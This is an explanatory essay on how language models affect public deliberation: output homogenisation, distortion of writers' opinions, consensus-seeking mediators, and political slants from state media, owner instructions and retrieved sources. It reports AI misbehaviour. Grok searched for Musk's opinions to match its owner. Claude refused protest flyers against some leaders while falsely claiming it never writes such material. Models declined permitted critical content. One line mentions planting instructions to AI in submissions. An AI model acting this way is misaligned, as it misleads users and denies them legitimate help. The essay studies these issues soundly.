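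These similarity scores are hard to interpret without a baseline. Jiang and colleagues mention that randomly paired answers score between 0.1 and 0.2, but those pairs mostly answer different requests. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that answers from any writers who stay on topic would score higher than that. As a stricter baseline, they propose pairs of answers to the same request that express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief.

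Using answers from the original study, Schaeffer and colleagues found that pairs of answers expressing different ideas had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs scored above 0.8, depending on whether a language model or a clustering algorithm decided which ideas were different. A score above 0.8 therefore doesn't show that two answers make the same point.

Sharing a request can't explain all of the similarity between answers. Jiang and colleagues found that 61% of all pairs of answers to the same request had a similarity score above 0.8, even with a sampling method intended to increase variety. That is two to three times the share among pairs with different ideas.

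Schaeffer and colleagues also had a language model label what each answer compared time to. In 750 answers from 15 models, a river appeared in 80.5% and a weaver in 13.6%. In the original study's answers, the figures were 90.2% and 3.3%. The answers contain one dominant image and many rare ones, rather than the two clusters previously described, but that is hardly more varied.

In the same data, the effective number can depend heavily on which answers are counted. It was 6.2 for all the comparisons in the 750 answers, but 132 of those answers offered several metaphors to choose from. Among the 617 that gave a single metaphor, it was 1.9. Time was also an unusually favourable example for the hivemind claim, because answers about it were among the least varied across the twelve topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried.

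They then reworded the prompt in five ways, including asking for originality and for no clichés, which made the embeddings more varied. Under the strongest rewordings, the most common idea's share fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers that the labelling model could classify, but the share it couldn't classify roughly doubled. The effective number of ideas rose from 3.3 to about 4.0, which could be chance. Rewording the prompt seems to make models repeat their most common idea less often, but it is unclear whether it makes them produce a wider range of ideas.

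Schaeffer and colleagues quote Jiang and colleagues as concluding that "more generalizable solutions are needed at the model training level". Another version of Jiang and colleagues' paper, *Artificial Hivemind*, treats training as one part of a broader solution. The prompt results count against the stronger claim, since a company or a council can change a prompt without retraining the model.

Despite the dispute, there is good evidence that models tend to repeat certain answers, and that different models often have the same most common answer. It is still unclear whether people's answers would vary more. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so models that do so may accurately reflect human habits. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers for comparison, but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions. Neither paper tested arguments about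 policy, and a model that keeps repeating one metaphor might still produce a dozen different objections to a congestion charge.

### Arguments about public policy

*Argument Collapse* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026) provides the missing human baseline for public debates. It uses 1,039 short essays from 195 New York Times debates, in each of which the newspaper invited several people to answer one question. Five models from different companies answered the same questions. A judge model then extracted each essay's main argument and marked which arguments substantially overlapped.

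Their main measure is the unique rate, the expected share of arguments in a sample of fixed size that match no other argument in that sample. Suppose nine people write about the charge and two of them make the same argument. If a random sample of five includes one of those two, the other four are drawn from the remaining eight people, so there is a 50% chance that the sample also includes the match. The seven unmatched arguments count fully and the two matched ones count half, so the unique rate is 8 ÷ 9, or 89%. Fixing the sample size stops larger groups from looking more repetitive because they have more chances to match.

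Among the human writers, 65.3% of main arguments were unique, compared with 3.4% among the models. In longer essays from Boston Review, a political magazine, the figures were 78.6% and 18.4%. Among people who shared a main argument, 41.0% of supporting points were unique, compared with 9.1% for the models. People often cited a particular case, such as Hurricane Sandy, whereas models wrote that "research indicates" something.

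The gap would probably be smaller for letters to a council, because editors who commission a debate presumably look for writers who will say different things, and nobody selects residents that way. Kim and colleagues also reduced each model's answers to one representative argument before comparing the models, which discards the rarer arguments that a model makes on some runs.

Asking a model for a set of different essays raised the unique rate to between 45% and 82%, depending on the model. Google's Gemini scored higher than the human writers. But each model covered only about half of the distinct arguments that people had made. All five models together covered 98% of the arguments that several people had made and 68% of those that only one person had made. A model can therefore get a high diversity score and still miss points that only people in a particular situation, such as night workers,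 would think of.

Training may make models' arguments more alike. Kim and colleagues tested six automated evaluators, including some trained on human preferences, and all six favoured essays with common arguments over essays with unusual ones. Developers use similar evaluators to train models. If those evaluators share the preference, models would learn to favour common arguments too.

Comments on proposed US regulations offer a comparison with less selected writers. Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026), in *DOCKET*, compared models' comments on 558 sets of proposed rules with those that individuals, companies and organisations had actually submitted. Only 18% to 30% of the models' claims matched a human claim. That figure alone doesn't show a loss of variety, since unmatched claims could be useful new points. The mix of arguments is more revealing:

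| Share of claims | Human commenters | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| About procedure | 15.7% | 60.3% |
| About what is right or fair | 26.6% | 4.5% |
| From personal experience | 5.8% | 0.8% |
| Opposed to the proposal | 30.4% | 5.1% |

The benchmark's question is how a rule should change. This wording invites amendments rather than outright opposition, which may explain part of the result in the last row. It is less likely to explain why arguments about fairness nearly disappeared. Models also spread their comments over 78% to 99% of a proposal's provisions, whereas people commented on 46% and concentrated on a few of those. An official reading the models' comments would learn little about which provisions people minded most.

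In both studies the models wrote alone, but residents usually write with a model's help. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) used a natural experiment on Change.org, a petition website that added an AI writing tool in 2023. Access to the tool changed the vocabulary of petitions and made them more alike, but did not improve their outcomes. This evidence comes from real campaigns, but petitions that sound alike can still demand different things.

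### How AI changes the way opinions come across

The largest study of people writing political opinions with AI, *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), measured how readers perceived the writers and their opinions. In the study, 2,939 people in the UK wrote about political proposals with and without AI, and 11,091 others rated the texts without knowing that AI was involved.

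In the main experiment, each of 1,501 writers responded to three proposals. They rated their agreement, listed their reasons and wrote a paragraph. Claude, ChatGPT or DeepSeek then received one of these three inputs and wrote its own version of the paragraph. Writers edited that version until they felt it reflected their opinion, and chose which paragraph they preferred. Readers rated every paragraph and its writer on 29 attributes. Here are some of the average differences on a scale from 0 to 100:

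| Attribute | Change with AI |
|---|---|
| Extremity of political opinion | +4.5 |
| Confidence | +7.8 |
| Clarity | +9.5 |
| Informativeness | +23.4 |
| Optimism | +9.6 |
| Anger | −3.7 |

Readers also thought the writers were better educated and richer. All three models changed readers' impressions in much the same direction. The changes were largest when the model had only a rating, but they persisted when it had the writer's full paragraph.

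Ratings of AI-assisted paragraphs varied less on 22 of the 29 attributes. This happened partly because AI changed the weakest writing most. Writers at the 10th percentile of perceived confidence gained 18.3 points, while those at the 90th gained 2.6. The standard deviation fell from 24.1 to 20.5.

Some of this narrowing is welcome, because a resident who struggles to write clearly deserves to be understood. But officials also lose information, because a letter from someone who is unsure about the charge may now read much like one from someone who is certain.

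Writing that is more uniform in tone can also make a debate look more divided, if it makes supporters seem more strongly in favour and opponents more strongly against. In *Argument Collapse*, models took a strong side less often than people did (63% of essays on two-sided questions, compared with 76%), but those models had to choose a side themselves, whereas Röttger and colleagues' writers supplied one. Models may take strong positions less often when they have to choose, but argue forcefully for a position they are given, which would explain the different results.

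Writers edited only 23% of the AI drafts, mostly in minor ways, and preferred the AI version to their own in 63% of cases. Yet when Röttger and colleagues asked how acceptable various changes would be, most writers disliked the idea of seeming more extreme. A council therefore can't assume that a letter accurately reflects its sender's views just because the sender approved it. People may edit more carefully when a decision affects their own street, but the experiment could not test this.

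### Three attempts to reduce the distortion

Röttger and colleagues first tried telling writers about the problem. In a new group of 669 writers, some had to acknowledge a pop-up notice, for example that AI tends to make political opinions seem more extreme. The notices had no reliable effect on how often writers edited the drafts or preferred them.

The next attempt was a 113-word instruction telling the model to preserve the writer's stance. In this experiment, AI increased apparent extremity by 7.4 points without the instruction and by 6.2 points with it, a difference that chance could explain.

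Selecting among several drafts worked better. Röttger and colleagues used the readers' ratings to train two models. One predicted the stance readers would see in an AI draft, and the other used the writer's list of reasons to predict the stance they would see in the writer's own paragraph. The system generated several drafts and picked the one whose predicted stance was closest to that predicted for the writer's paragraph. This cut the distortion from 7.4 points to 3.4.

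The share of writers who preferred the AI version fell from 58.9% to 48.8% with the selected drafts, probably because these drafts also made them seem less confident and less clear. Readers tend to see confident, clear writers as more extreme, so it is hard to make a writer seem less extreme without losing the other two qualities. Röttger and colleagues conclude that developers will have little incentive to offer less distorting assistants unless someone solves this problem. The method also targeted extremity rather than variety, so a council worried about identical letters would need a different selection criterion.

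Two further experiments tested whether the distortions affect readers. In a game with real money, 802 readers entrusted writers who had used AI with an average of 1.56 pence more, out of 20 pence, than writers who had not. Among 7,996 other readers, AI-assisted paragraphs shifted opinions by 1.41 points more on a 100-point scale than human ones. The extra shift was 2.87 points where AI had changed readers' impressions most, and undetectable where it had changed them little. Röttger and colleagues attribute the effect to distortion, but AI changed impressions most where the original writing was weak, so better writing may explain part of the effect.

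### The Habermas Machine

So far, convergence has looked like a side effect. Google DeepMind built the Habermas Machine to produce it. The system takes its name from Jürgen Habermas, a philosopher who grounds legitimate decisions in the exchange of reasons, and it drafts statements that a divided group can accept:

1. Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
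2. A language model uses the opinions to write many candidate statements for the group.
3. A second model predicts how each member would rank the candidates, and a voting rule combines the predicted rankings to select the best ones.
4. Members rank the selected statements and write critiques of the winner.
5. The system uses the critiques to write and select revised statements, and the members vote again.

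*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler et al., 2024) reported that groups were less divided after using an AI mediator, while groups whose members only shared their opinions were not. According to the abstract, the experiments had 5,734 participants, who rated the AI's statements as more informative, clear and unbiased than those of human mediators. More than 56% preferred the AI statements. The system was an early demonstration, built on a model that is now very old.

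The comparison with sharing opinions shows that reading other people's views was not enough to bring a group together, but it doesn't show what did. Members might have found a good reason in the statement, settled for a compromise that sounded fair, or trusted the statement because a machine had written it. Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg raised the last possibility in a letter to *Science* in May 2025. According to MINT Lab's summary, *Letter in Science (2025)*, they argue that participants may have trusted the system because they misunderstood design choices such as how it ranks statements.

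*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reviews several other critics who object to the goal. Volpe argues that Habermas did not think deliberation should be structured to end in consensus, so a system that searches for the most acceptable statement may work against the free exchange he had in mind. In *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, Palomo Hernández examines the idea of democracy built into the system. The choices of training data, what to optimise and how to combine rankings all reflect a view of what deliberation is for.

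These objections have some force because members never answer each other directly. They send opinions and critiques to the system, and a member's reason reaches the others only if the system includes it in a statement. Enríquez and colleagues distinguish deliberation, in which people justify their views to each other and may change them, from merely adding up preferences. The Habermas Machine falls between the two, because a well-written statement can carry a good reason from one member to another, but members can also approve a statement without considering anybody's reasons.

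### Telling reasons from a shared tool

A fall in disagreement looks the same whether reasons or the tool caused it, so an auditor needs other evidence. The auditor can ask members what changed their minds. If reasons persuaded them, they should be able to name a consideration that was new to them, and the auditor should be able to find it in another member's opinion or in the facts the group received. People can invent explanations afterwards, so this test is suggestive at best.

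Changing the mediator is a stronger test. Suppose two groups start with average support for the charge of 30 and 70 out of 100. With one model as mediator, both end near 55. With another model, similar groups given the same information end near 45. Opinions converge in both cases, but the 10-point difference comes from the choice of model. If the groups had ended at the same level of support with either model, or with a human mediator, their opinions and the evidence would more likely explain the result.

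The auditor could also tell half the groups that a person wrote the statement. If the same words produced less agreement in those groups, trust in AI would explain some of the convergence, as Cohen and Kugelberg suspect.

In a follow-up with a representative sample of the UK public, separate groups that used the Habermas Machine moved in the same direction on some questions. They may have found the same arguments convincing, or the system may have stressed the same arguments in every group. A simulation, *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics* (2026), shows that a tool could have this effect without favouring either side. When simulated people who mostly shared a view consulted a model instructed to be neutral, it pulled their opinions towards the middle. Language models played the people, however, so the experiment still needs to be run with human participants.

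### From similar texts to similar opinions

In their review *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*, Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025) make the much wider claim that language models threaten variety in how people write, what perspectives they hold and how they reason. Because models learn to predict likely text, they favour common ways of putting things. People who use them pick up those habits, and their writing becomes training data for later models, which strengthens the pattern.

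The evidence is strongest for writing. Studies in the review found that stylistic variety had fallen on Reddit and in scientific papers. When Indian participants used AI suggestions to write about subjects such as food, their essays became more like those of Americans and lost details specific to their culture. People who brainstormed with ChatGPT had more ideas than people working unaided, but their ideas were less varied.

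For opinions, the review relies heavily on the experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, in which slanted autocomplete changed people's attitudes. That experiment shows that assistants can influence opinions, but not that they make opinions more alike. Its two assistants pushed people in opposite directions, so a country where half the population used each would end up more divided. Opinions would converge only if most people's assistants drew them towards the same position.

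People's positions moved closer together after they used the Habermas Machine, but its makers built it to find common ground. Two experiments with AI systems that had no such aim give little sign of convergence. In *DeliberationBench*, opinions were no less spread out after the policy conversations than before. In *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse* (Argyle, Bail and colleagues, 2023), an AI assistant suggested rewordings during online arguments about a divisive political issue. When one person had the assistant, what they wrote changed, their partner rated the conversation more highly, and both became more willing to let opponents speak, but neither side's policy positions changed.

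These experiments were short, and Sourati and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tracked the long-term effects of relying on language models. A proper test would follow three groups for months, one all using the same model, one using a mixture of models and one using none. Researchers would record people's reasons as well as their positions, since either could converge without the other.

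## Finding out whose interests a dominant frame serves

If residents, chatbots and officials all come to describe a congestion charge mainly as a traffic measure, traffic has become the dominant frame, and somebody may gain from that. Critics often warn that AI will entrench dominant narratives. The warning combines four claims, and evidence for one of them is not evidence for the others:

| Claim | What an auditor has to show | Example |
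|---|---|---|
| Direction | The slant favours an identifiable side | Answers regularly play down the cost to drivers |
| Duration | The slant survives updates and new models | Tests a year apart find the same slant |
| Reach | Many people encounter it | Most residents who look up the charge read a slanted answer |
| Feedback | Slanted text enters the material that later systems or officials rely on | A council report repeats the chatbot's wording, and the next chatbot retrieves the report |

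A slant with only the first three properties can do harm for years, but it ends when the company or council corrects it. Feedback could keep the slant going even after the correction.

*Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) cites company figures of over 900 million monthly users for both OpenAI and Google. These figures are only an upper limit on how many people a frame reaches, because most users never ask about a given issue and those who do may get different answers.

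### Intended slants and convenient ones

A slant can benefit people who did not plan it. If a council's chatbot retrieves mostly the council's own press releases, its answers will probably favour the council, even if nobody intended that. A system's owner can also intend a slant and fail to produce it.

An auditor can judge who benefits by reading the answers and asking who would gain if residents believed them. Establishing intent takes other evidence, such as an instruction, an email or a contract. The council needs that evidence before it accuses anyone of manipulation, but it only needs to know the cause of a slant to correct it.

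Slants can enter by at least six routes, and each needs its own test:

| Route | Evidence that would establish it |
|---|---|
| Over-represented views in training data | Copies of one model answer differently after training on different mixes of text |
| State-controlled media in training data | The state's phrases appear in the data, extra training on them shifts answers, and answers differ by language |
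| Instructions from a developer or owner | One model answers differently under the old and new instructions, which the company has published or an outsider has obtained |
| Legal censorship | Answers change when the developer tunes the model, and documents link the change to a legal demand |
| Retrieved sources | Answers change when the auditor removes the sources |
| The body that commissions a consultation | Procurement records and early drafts show who chose the system and the questions, and other questions produce different results |

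### Training data and state media

The text that models learn from over-represents some people. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (Vlahos, Bied and De Bie, 2026) cites an argument that much of Wikipedia's bias comes from its editors, who are mostly Western, young, white and male, and from sources written by similar people. A skew in the text doesn't prove a skew in the answers, so researchers need to change the text and see whether the answers change.

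The most thorough attempt concerns governments. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public collection of training text, for long passages from news articles that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. About 3.1 million documents matched, which is 1.64% of the total and 41 times the number from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%, depending on the keyword. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who excluded those sites would still collect most of the matching text.

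Waight and colleagues then gave Llama 2, a small open-weight model from Meta, extra training on different kinds of Chinese text. After it was trained on 6,400 scripted articles, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to China's government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Unscripted state-controlled news on the same topics and dates had a weaker effect.

Outsiders can't retrain commercial models this way, so the researchers compared languages instead. They asked the same questions in Chinese and English, translated the answers into one language and had nine assistants judge unlabelled pairs. The assistants judged the answer to the question asked in Chinese more favourable to China's government 75% of the time, compared with about 50% for questions that weren't about China. The team also studied 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of a language's speakers. Where the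 press was less free, models tended to be more favourable to the government in the local language than in English.

People who write in Chinese might be more favourable to China even without state control, which could explain part of the language gap. The retraining experiment suggests this isn't the whole explanation, because scripted articles had a stronger effect than ordinary Chinese web text. But nobody outside the companies knows how closely the experiment resembles the training of a commercial model. Countries with less press freedom also differ from others in many other ways.

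Waight and colleagues think this influence has so far been unintentional. Governments wrote the articles to persuade readers, and developers later collected them because they were free and plentiful. Now that governments know the articles have this influence, they have a reason to seek it deliberately.

Messing, one of the co-authors, repeated the main tests on 2026 models because the original models dated from 2023 and 2024. Every newer model was still more favourable to Chinese leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English, and the newer models could complete far more of the state's distinctive phrases from memory than the older ones.

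### Grok's instructions

The best-documented changes to a chatbot's politics involve Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI. In February 2025, its instructions briefly stopped it from naming Musk or Donald Trump as spreaders of misinformation. Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, reports that xAI blamed an employee for changing the instructions without approval. The change benefited Musk, but by xAI's account he did not order it. In May, Grok began raising claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa, an episode that prompted Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*. xAI acknowledged that a software change had steered Grok towards the subject.

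Musk complained that Grok was "parroting legacy media". In July 2025, xAI told Grok to assume that some information from the media was biased. Fortune (2025) reports that Grok then told a user that electing more Democrats would be "detrimental", and cited the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank.

The New York Times made a more systematic comparison by putting 41 political questions from NORC, a survey organisation at the University of Chicago, to Grok under the different instructions xAI had used over time (The Decoder, *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*). By 11 July, answers to more than half of the questions had moved right, especially on government and the economy, according to FlowingData (2025). But about a third had moved left, mostly on social issues such as abortion. Musk, who had promised to fix Grok's "woke" answers, seems to have got only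 part of what he wanted.

This is strong evidence that the instructions mattered. The Decoder also reports that a business version without the public instructions gave more neutral answers. The evidence of entrenchment is weaker, because later changes moved Grok back towards neutrality, according to Digital Watch's *Musk's influence puts Grok at the centre of AI bias debate*.

A model can also favour its owner without being told to. Users found that Grok 4 sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before answering. According to xAI's explanation, quoted in Willison (2025), the model reasoned that it had no opinions of its own and searched for what xAI or Musk had said to match the company's views. xAI then added an instruction to answer from independent analysis.

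*Don't Change My View* (2025) proposes detecting ideological steering by comparing an AI system's answers under its original instructions with its answers under altered ones. Outsiders can make this comparison when the developer publishes the instructions. In one test, the researchers rewrote Grok 4's published instructions to favour a conservative Christian worldview, and their method appeared to detect the change.

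When a company replaces the whole model, the cause is harder to find. Timoneda used scripted users with different political identities to ask Grok about abortion, and scored its answers from 0 (most opposed to legal abortion) to 10. In February 2026, when Grok 3 took a position, its answers averaged 9.2 for strongly liberal users and 1.9 for moderately conservative users. By July, Grok 4.3 had stopped agreeing with liberals, giving strongly liberal users answers between 3.9 and 4.7, but it still agreed with conservatives, giving moderate conservatives an average of 3.6 and strong conservatives 0.8.

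Timoneda can't tell whether xAI intended this or it was a side effect of other training decisions. Grok 3 is no longer available, so the comparison was possible only because Timoneda had saved the February conversations. A council that wants to know whether a slant lasts should keep its test questions and the full answers from the start.

### Checking a slant against the owner's interests

xAI also runs Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia written by its language model. In November 2026, Koch and Posztos (2026), in *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum*, compared its biographies of 1,614 American politicians with Wikipedia's. Software estimated, sentence by sentence, how likely it was that the author supported conservatives or liberals.

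In an earlier comparison in February, 89% of Republicans' biographies read as more conservative on Grokipedia than on Wikipedia, while Democrats' biographies hardly differed on average. On both sites, biographies read as more conservative the more conservatively a politician had voted in Congress, but the relationship was about twice as steep on Grokipedia. Biographies of very liberal politicians therefore read as more liberal there than on Wikipedia, and those of very conservative politicians as more conservative, with a smaller overall shift to the right. The difference between the parties seems to come mainly from this steeper relationship, rather than from favouritism towards Republicans.

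Koch and Posztos then tested whether the slant served Musk. They compared the biographies of 27 Republicans in races where Musk's political action committee had spent at least $100,000 with those of 31 Republicans in similarly contested races without his money. The first group's biographies had shifted right by 0.172 on the researchers' scale and the second group's by 0.156, a difference that chance could easily explain.

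This kind of test is useful because it starts from a specific interest and checks whether the slant is stronger where that interest is at stake. But here it covers only one of Musk's interests and leaves out articles on his companies and their competitors. The software also can't distinguish taking a politician's side from describing the politician's views. All these shifts are relative to Wikipedia. Vlahos and colleagues cite earlier research that found mostly left-leaning framing in both encyclopedias, with Grokipedia modestly to the right of Wikipedia.

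### Chinese models and the law

China's government can regulate its AI companies directly, so a slant in a Chinese model may come from the law as well as from training data. The clearest example is DeepSeek V4 Pro, which Messing found was overwhelmingly favourable to China in both Chinese and English, and the most favourable of nine current models in each language. If state media in Chinese training text were the only cause, the model's English answers should have been noticeably less favourable.

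In the Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), an older DeepSeek model, V3, gave favourable answers to all 60 opinion questions about China's government and leaders. The Board ran the model on an American company's cloud service with the safety filters off, so the slant must be in the model itself. A foreign council that ran the same model on its own computers would probably get the same slant.

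Neither test proves that a legal demand caused the slant. DeepSeek may have trained on more state media than its foreign competitors, or its staff may have tuned the model cautiously without a specific order. Comparing the model before and after tuning would help show whether the slant came from the training data or the tuning, but only company or government documents could show why the developers made their choices.

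### Which leaders models will criticise

The Oversight Board, an independent body that Meta funds through a trust, reviews Meta's decisions about content on its platforms. Its July 2026 study tested whether models from American and Chinese companies are less willing to criticise governments that punish criticism.

In March 2026, the Board sent seven requests to ten models from six companies. Two asked for critical material (a protest flyer and a satirical limerick), three asked for yes-or-no opinions, and two asked for content that justified or depicted violence. Each request concerned one of four leaders or institutions in one of ten places. Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities, while Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US do not. The Board sent each request five times, in English, through the developer interface from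 an Australian internet address, and received 13,524 usable answers.

Models refused 34% of requests for flyers and limericks about the restrictive countries, and 14% of those about the permissive ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for instance, refused every request for a flyer against Xi Jinping and wrote every one against Donald Trump and King Charles. Its replies sometimes included the false claim that it never wrote such material about any leader. Three of the five permissive places are Chile, Japan and Taiwan, so the contrast is not simply between Western and authoritarian leaders.

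The Board says it can't determine the cause, but its results help to compare several explanations:

- **Sympathy for these governments.** This fits badly. Models refused opinion questions equally often for both groups of countries (41%), and when they answered, they were less likely to say that people should support the restrictive governments.
- **Compliance with local law.** Some refusals mentioned laws against insulting the monarch. But a model's stated reasons are unreliable, and Taiwan has no such enforced law and still had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten.
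- **Concern for people's safety.** Models refused flyers more often than limericks in nearly every case. They were also more likely to say that there were no good reasons to protest against restrictive governments, and 57% of those answers mentioned risk in their reasoning, against 12% for permissive ones.
- **Associations learned from text.** If much of what models read treats criticism of China or the status of Taiwan as sensitive, they may learn to avoid both. This would explain Taiwan better than the law does.

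Caution about safety probably explains much of the difference, because the flyer request placed the protest in the country being criticised. Carrying a flyer against the king in Bangkok can lead to prison. The Board worries about people in Brisbane who want to protest against China or Saudi Arabia, but it did not test that case. Repeating the requests with the protest in Brisbane would separate caution about safety from the other explanations. An auditor could also invent a country, vary only its laws and see whether refusals change.

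Even if caution is the cause, the restrictive governments benefit, because their critics get less help. An auditor can report that benefit without claiming that anyone intended it.

### Retrieved sources

Many chatbots search the web before they answer, so people who publish a lot of free material can influence the answers without dealing with the chatbot's maker. In September 2026, the company NewsGuard tested this with partisan websites that look like local newspapers. Its analysts published the results in Politico. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) summarises them.

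NewsGuard asked seven chatbots election questions involving six left-leaning and six right-leaning sites. Of the 168 answers, 48.2% cited at least one partisan site, but only one answer identified a cited site as partisan. The wording of 7.7% of the answers mentioned a partisan site and no other source. A voter who asked about Alaska's Senate race could be referred to The Alaska Independent, run by American Independent Media, or The Alaska Navigator, run by the Republican-aligned group One Nation, without learning who ran it.

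ChatGPT cited such sites in 70.8% of its answers and Grok in 29.2%, with the other five in between. Judging by the percentages, each chatbot gave only 24 answers, so chance could explain many of the smaller differences. The overall rate is probably higher than it would be for ordinary election questions, because the test involved sites that NewsGuard already knew about. NewsGuard also has a commercial interest in the result, because it sells source ratings, including through a $4.95-a-month browser extension that displays them inside ChatGPT and Gemini.

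Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3% of answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9%. NewsGuard notes that the left-leaning networks had published much more often during the period, so the supply of articles alone could explain the gap, even if the chatbots had no political bias. The sites' owners presumably wanted to influence readers, but the chatbot companies may not have intended to help them.

NewsGuard counted citations but did not measure whether the answers were slanted. An auditor could test for slant by asking each question several times, with and without the partisan sites blocked, and comparing the considerations in the answers. If the framing stays the same, the citations matter less than they seem to.

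### The body that asks the questions

A council that consults residents influences the result before any AI system processes a response. Suppose it asks "How should the congestion charge work?" and offers boxes for prices, hours and exemptions. Residents who oppose any charge have no obvious place to say so, and even an accurate summary will be mostly about those three topics. The body running a consultation often also chooses the software, approves the themes and publishes the summary, as Canada's government did with its AI strategy.

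Expert material gives the people who write it similar influence. Frazier and Reddie admit that in specialised fields, their proposed citizens' panels would follow whichever expert framing was most persuasive. A model that matched the panel would then partly reproduce the framing of the committee that wrote the briefing. Frazier and Reddie also suggest that a congressional office might overlook different policy options depending on whether it used Claude, Grok or ChatGPT, and that officials who use one model for years might gradually adopt how it frames problems. They present this as a concern, not a finding.

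An essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute criticises much of the research on AI and deliberation for imagining disinterested individuals who reason together and ignoring the organised groups that compete for power. An auditor who accepts this criticism should ask which groups helped to write the questions, as well as how accurately the system summarised the answers. Procurement records, early drafts and minutes can show which groups were involved. The council could also test the effect of the framing by randomly giving half of respondents an open question, such as "What should the council do about traffic, if anything?"

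Participants can try to influence the outcome too, for instance by planting instructions to the AI system in their submissions. Gudiño-Rosero (2026) examines this risk in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*.

### The case against entrenchment

AI companies compete and their products differ, which is one reason to doubt that AI is entrenching a single narrative. Timoneda found that on abortion, OpenAI's model agreed with users of every political identity, Google's open-weight Gemma refused to take a position with anyone, and Grok agreed only with conservatives. A resident who dislikes one chatbot's answers can try another. But competition can't remove a slant that all the models share, such as the tendency to favour China's government more in Chinese.

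Chalmers University reported that many models are close to the centre of Swedish politics. Timoneda cites similar research by Barmettler, in which most models leaned left on questionnaires but voted like moderates on 48 real Swiss referendums. These findings make it less likely that the models are promoting one party's programme, but an average near the centre can hide unequal treatment. If refusals count as 5 out of 10, Grok 3 and Grok 4.3 averaged 5.1 and 4.7 on abortion, a difference too small to show clearly that the newer version had stopped agreeing with liberals. A centrist frame can also be dominant, for instance if every answer treats a charge as a question of price and none mentions free buses.

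People also have other sources, and they don't all use AI in the same way. *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (2026) found that after ChatGPT's release, comments by liberal-leaning authors moved further left and those by conservative-leaning authors moved further right. If ChatGPT caused these shifts, it strengthened two competing narratives instead of one.

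The evidence on how long slants last is mixed. xAI changed Grok's instructions several times within months, and each change could undo the last. Slants that come from text seem more stable. The language gap that Waight and colleagues found has persisted through two years of new models, and Grokipedia's shifts were almost the same in February and November 2026, despite an apparent partial rewrite in March.

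### Feedback

Feedback has the least evidence of the four claims. A simple model shows why it matters so much. Suppose that in each round, AI-written text becomes source material for the next system, which keeps a share k of the old slant and adds a fresh slant b:

slant in the next round = k × current slant + b

If each round carries over k times the previous slant and adds b points of fresh slant, the total settles at b ÷ (1 − k), provided k is below 1. With 1 point of fresh slant per round, it settles at 1.25 points if k is 0.2 and at 5 points if k is 0.8. Three rounds after someone removes the source of fresh slant, almost none remains if k is 0.2, but 2.6 points remain if k is 0.8. A round might take minutes for a system that searches the web, or a year or more for one that learns from new training data.

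Nobody has measured k for political framing. Grokipedia comes closest to a real example. In *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn't Tell Anyone*, Koch and Posztos report, using figures from DiResta and Robertson (2026), that AI systems had cited the site about 356,000 times by March 2026. They also report that it stopped reviewing readers' proposed corrections, so a slanted sentence may stay there longer. The citations show that AI-written text reaches other AI systems, but not that it made their answers more slanted.

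To test that, an auditor could ask a chatbot about the same politicians with Grokipedia allowed and then blocked. For training data, researchers could check whether later models can complete distinctive phrases from AI-written articles, as Waight and colleagues did with state media. A council can look for feedback in its own records by searching its reports for sentences from earlier AI summaries. It should also check whether the reports leave out the same concerns as the summaries did, because an official can repeat an omission without copying any text.

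## Faults that a passing audit does not reveal

A chatbot can give every resident much the same answer, however they word the question, and that answer can favour one side. The chatbot will still pass tests that compare its answers with each other, because those tests measure differences and there are hardly any.

### Why a uniform bias passes

Here are invented slant scores for two chatbots that answered five wordings of a question about the congestion charge, from −10 (wholly against) to +10 (wholly in favour):

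| Wording | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| "Explain the congestion charge" | −2 | 3 |
| "What is the driving charge?" | −1 | 4 |
| "How would the charge work?" | 0 | 5 |
| "Tell me about paying to drive into town" | 1 | 6 |
| "What would the charge change?" | 2 | 7 |
| Average | 0 | 5 |
| Standard deviation | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Largest gap between answers | 4 | 4 |

The two chatbots are equally consistent. B's extra 5 points are the constant in the slant model, and this constant cancels out when an auditor subtracts one answer from another. Testing a thousand more wordings would measure the spread more precisely, but the chatbots would still score the same on consistency.

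The averages differ, but an auditor needs an outside standard to call either one a fault. Whoever decided what a score of zero means already set a standard. If the auditor had defined zero as an answer like B's, A would look slanted against the charge. If the question is whether charges cut traffic, and nearly every study finds that they do, B may be more accurate than A.

*Confirming Our Biases?* (Adas, Tsvilodub and colleagues, 2026) tested whether six models adapt their answers to a user's stated beliefs. In some prompts, the user said that abortion was totally justified, or totally unjustified, and then asked a yes-or-no question about it. The design is symmetric, so a model that ignores the user's belief should agree with it half the time. But a model that told everyone abortion was justified, or told everyone it was unjustified, would also agree with half of the users. A score of 0.5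 is therefore good evidence that users' beliefs don't sway the model, but it doesn't show whether the model is one-sided.

Paired prompts are less vulnerable because they have a built-in standard that both sides deserve equally good help. But they still miss a frame that both answers share.

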